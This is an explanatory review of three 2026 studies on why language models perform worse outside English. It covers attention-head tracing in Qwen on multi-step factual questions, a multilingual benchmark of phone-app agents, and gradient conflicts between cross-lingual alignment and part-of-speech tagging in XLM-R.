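A failure of this kind is easier to locate when the problem has a few known steps. *Bridging the Language Gap* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied questions such as "What is the capital of the country of citizenship of Anna Faris?" The model has to identify her country as the United States, then name its capital, Washington. Qwen 2.5 7B did this in English but answered "Toronto" in Italian.

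The team traced the neurons and attention heads that most influenced such answers. Many of the neurons were the same across languages, including those for America and Washington. Seven of the ten most influential heads were also the same in English, Chinese, Japanese and Arabic. In the Anna Faris example, one shared head led to the neurons for America in English but to those for Canada in Italian. When the researchers strengthened the America neurons tenfold and suppressed the Canada neurons, the Italian answer became "Washington".

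Sun and colleagues conclude that the model has the knowledge in both languages but can't always retrieve it. The intervention supports only part of this, because the researchers supplied the link between Anna Faris and her country themselves by activating the America neurons. The experiment shows that the model can get from the United States to Washington when the question is in Italian, but not that it can find her citizenship from the Italian question.

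Picking Canada by mistake is also unlikely to be the whole explanation for the wrong answer, "Toronto", since the capital of Canada is Ottawa. The model must have made another mistake at the next step, or it may have associated the words "Canada" and "Toronto" without looking up a capital.

To fix the fault, the team trained only the 40 most influential heads, which contain less than 2% of the model's parameters, on 2,000 Japanese questions that the model had answered correctly in English but not in Japanese. The table shows accuracy on new questions before and after this training.

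| Training | English | Japanese | Italian | Average of eight languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0% | 10.0% | 20.0% | 15.3% |
| The whole model | 12.3% | 22.4% | 18.8% | 15.2% |
| The 40 most influential heads | 27.4% | 20.3% | 22.1% | 18.6% |
| The 100 least influential heads | 26.7% | 17.1% | 21.5% | 17.6% |

Training on Japanese also improved the model's Italian and English, as expected if the languages share some of the same mechanisms. Training the whole model improved its Japanese even more but made its English much worse.

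However, the last row weakens the paper's explanation. Training the heads that seemed to matter least produced about two thirds of the average gain, but it should have done little if the failure lay only in the 40 influential heads. Much of the benefit may come from training attention heads while leaving the MLP blocks, which contain the shared neurons, unchanged.

The model answers most of these questions incorrectly in every language, including English. Misdirected attention can explain only the cases where it succeeds in English and fails in another language. The team repeated the work on Llama 3 8B but did not compare model sizes, so the study can't show whether larger models direct their attention more reliably.

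### The gap in tasks with many steps

Small failures add up when a model has to take many actions in a row. In *OMNILINGUALGAIA2*, Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues at Meta (2026) tested this with a benchmark for agents, which are models that use software to carry out a task. The agents work in a simulated phone with apps such as email and a calendar. The researchers machine-translated the tasks and the apps' contents from English into ten languages.

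All seven agents in the main comparison did worse outside English. When each agent had three attempts at a task, the gap ranged from 8.8 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 18.4 for Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B. To examine the effect of size, the team compared four models from the earlier Qwen 3.5 generation, with one attempt per task. Three of them use only some of their parameters for each token, so they have both a total and an active parameter count. The last column, calculated from the published scores, shows the gap as a share of the English score.

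| Qwen 3.5 model | Total parameters | Parameters used per token | English score | Gap to the average of the other ten | Share of English score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | 27.5% | 10.4 points | 38% |
| 35B-A3B | 35 billion | 3 billion | 17.8% | 8.1 points | 45% |
| 122B-A10B | 122 billion | 10 billion | 19.7% | 7.5 points | 38% |
| 397B-A17B | 397 billion | 17 billion | 31.6% | 12.7 points | 40% |

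Caciolai and colleagues report that the gap widens from about 8 to 13 points as models grow, but it doesn't rise steadily with either total parameters or parameters used per token. The starting figure of 8.1 points comes from the 35B-A3B model, which uses the fewest parameters per token. The smallest model by total parameters, the 27B, has a gap of 10.4 points. The largest model has the widest gap, but the 122B-A10B model has the narrowest.

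The gap doesn't widen as a share of the English score: the 35B-A3B model loses 45% of its score outside English, and the largest model loses 40%. A stronger model has more points to lose, so its gap in points can be wider even when it loses the same share of its score. The safest conclusion is that the larger Qwen models improved in most of the languages, but their scores in those languages didn't get much closer to their English scores.

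For Claude Opus 4.7, the team attributes 55% of the gap to real mistakes by the agent, 35% to faulty translation and 10% to errors in the automatic marking. Five people checked 140 of these judgments and agreed with 91% of them.

Some of the translation faults would mislead even a model that shared all its knowledge between languages. In one task, a user with two American contacts asks Claude to "Delete my contact from the US". The English singular suggests that something is wrong, and Claude asked which contact to delete. Chinese, Japanese and Indonesian don't have to mark the difference between one contact and several, and in those languages Claude deleted both. The translated request contained less information, so the different action isn't evidence that Claude failed to use its English knowledge.

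The real mistakes also give little evidence of missing facts. Claude made errors in numbers and categories about as often in other languages as in English. Most of the extra failures involved the wrong number of actions, such as a skipped step, or a poor final message. In many cases, Claude could do the task in the other language but didn't do so every time, so its reliability fell more than its ability. Its gap with English was 14.0 points with a single attempt, 9.1 when one success in three attempts was enough, and 17.5 when all three had to succeed.

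More reasoning didn't eliminate the gap. When the team tested Claude in Italian, Japanese and Turkish at two high reasoning settings, the gap averaged 9.2 points at the lower setting and 7.8 at the higher.

### Why closer representations may not improve transfer

If a model fails to use in one language what it learned in another, an obvious remedy is to train it to represent translations more similarly. Veitsman, Liu and Schütze (2026), in *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer*, tested this on XLM-R, a 270-million-parameter model that encodes text but doesn't generate it.

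The researchers trained copies of XLM-R on translated sentences in four pairs of languages, such as German and English. One training objective pulled the hidden states of translations together and pushed those of other sentences apart. Another did something similar for individual tokens, and a third was the model's usual task of filling in hidden words. The researchers then used only English examples to train each copy to sort sentences by topic and label each word's part of speech. They tested the copies on both tasks in nine other languages.

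The clearest result comes from the copies trained with all three objectives, when the researchers kept their hidden states fixed and trained only a final layer for each task. The same hidden states raised accuracy on topics by 10 to 13 percentage points, depending on the language pair, but lowered accuracy on word labels by 1 to 4 points.

"I am hungry" and "J'ai faim" mean the same thing, so a model that represents them similarly will more easily recognise their common topic. But "hungry" is an adjective and "faim" is a noun. If training makes the representations of the two words more similar, it can remove the difference needed to label their parts of speech.

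Veitsman and colleagues looked for this conflict in the gradients, which show how each objective would change the model's parameters. If training takes a small step of size η to improve alignment, the effect on another task is roughly

change in task error ≈ −η (g_task · g_alignment)

where each g is the gradient of one objective. When the gradients point in similar directions, the product is positive and the error falls. When they are at right angles, the product is zero and better alignment does nothing for the task, at least at first. The gradients for topics mostly agreed with those for alignment. The gradients for word labels were often close to a right angle or pointed the other way.

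When the researchers trained the whole model on each task instead of just a final layer, the earlier alignment made little difference, changing topic accuracy by between −4 and +1 points. Training the whole model can undo the alignment. It may also make the alignment unnecessary, since the original model already reached 88% topic accuracy when trained this way.

The study's training did not always improve alignment, which matters for its title. The copies trained on the token objective alone had the worst results for topics, but they did not bring languages closer together in the layer where the other copies did, so their poor results are evidence against that objective rather than against alignment.

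Even so, the results for the two tasks help explain why better-aligned hidden states in the tokenizer experiment didn't improve transfer. Similar representations are useful only if they keep the information a task requires and later layers can use it. A larger model could therefore have more similar hidden states for English and Swahili without giving better answers in Swahili. The comparison with large models isn't exact, because these researchers used extra training to make the languages' representations more similar. Similarity that develops while a model learns to predict text may be more useful, since the same training objective also produces the knowledge to be shared across languages.
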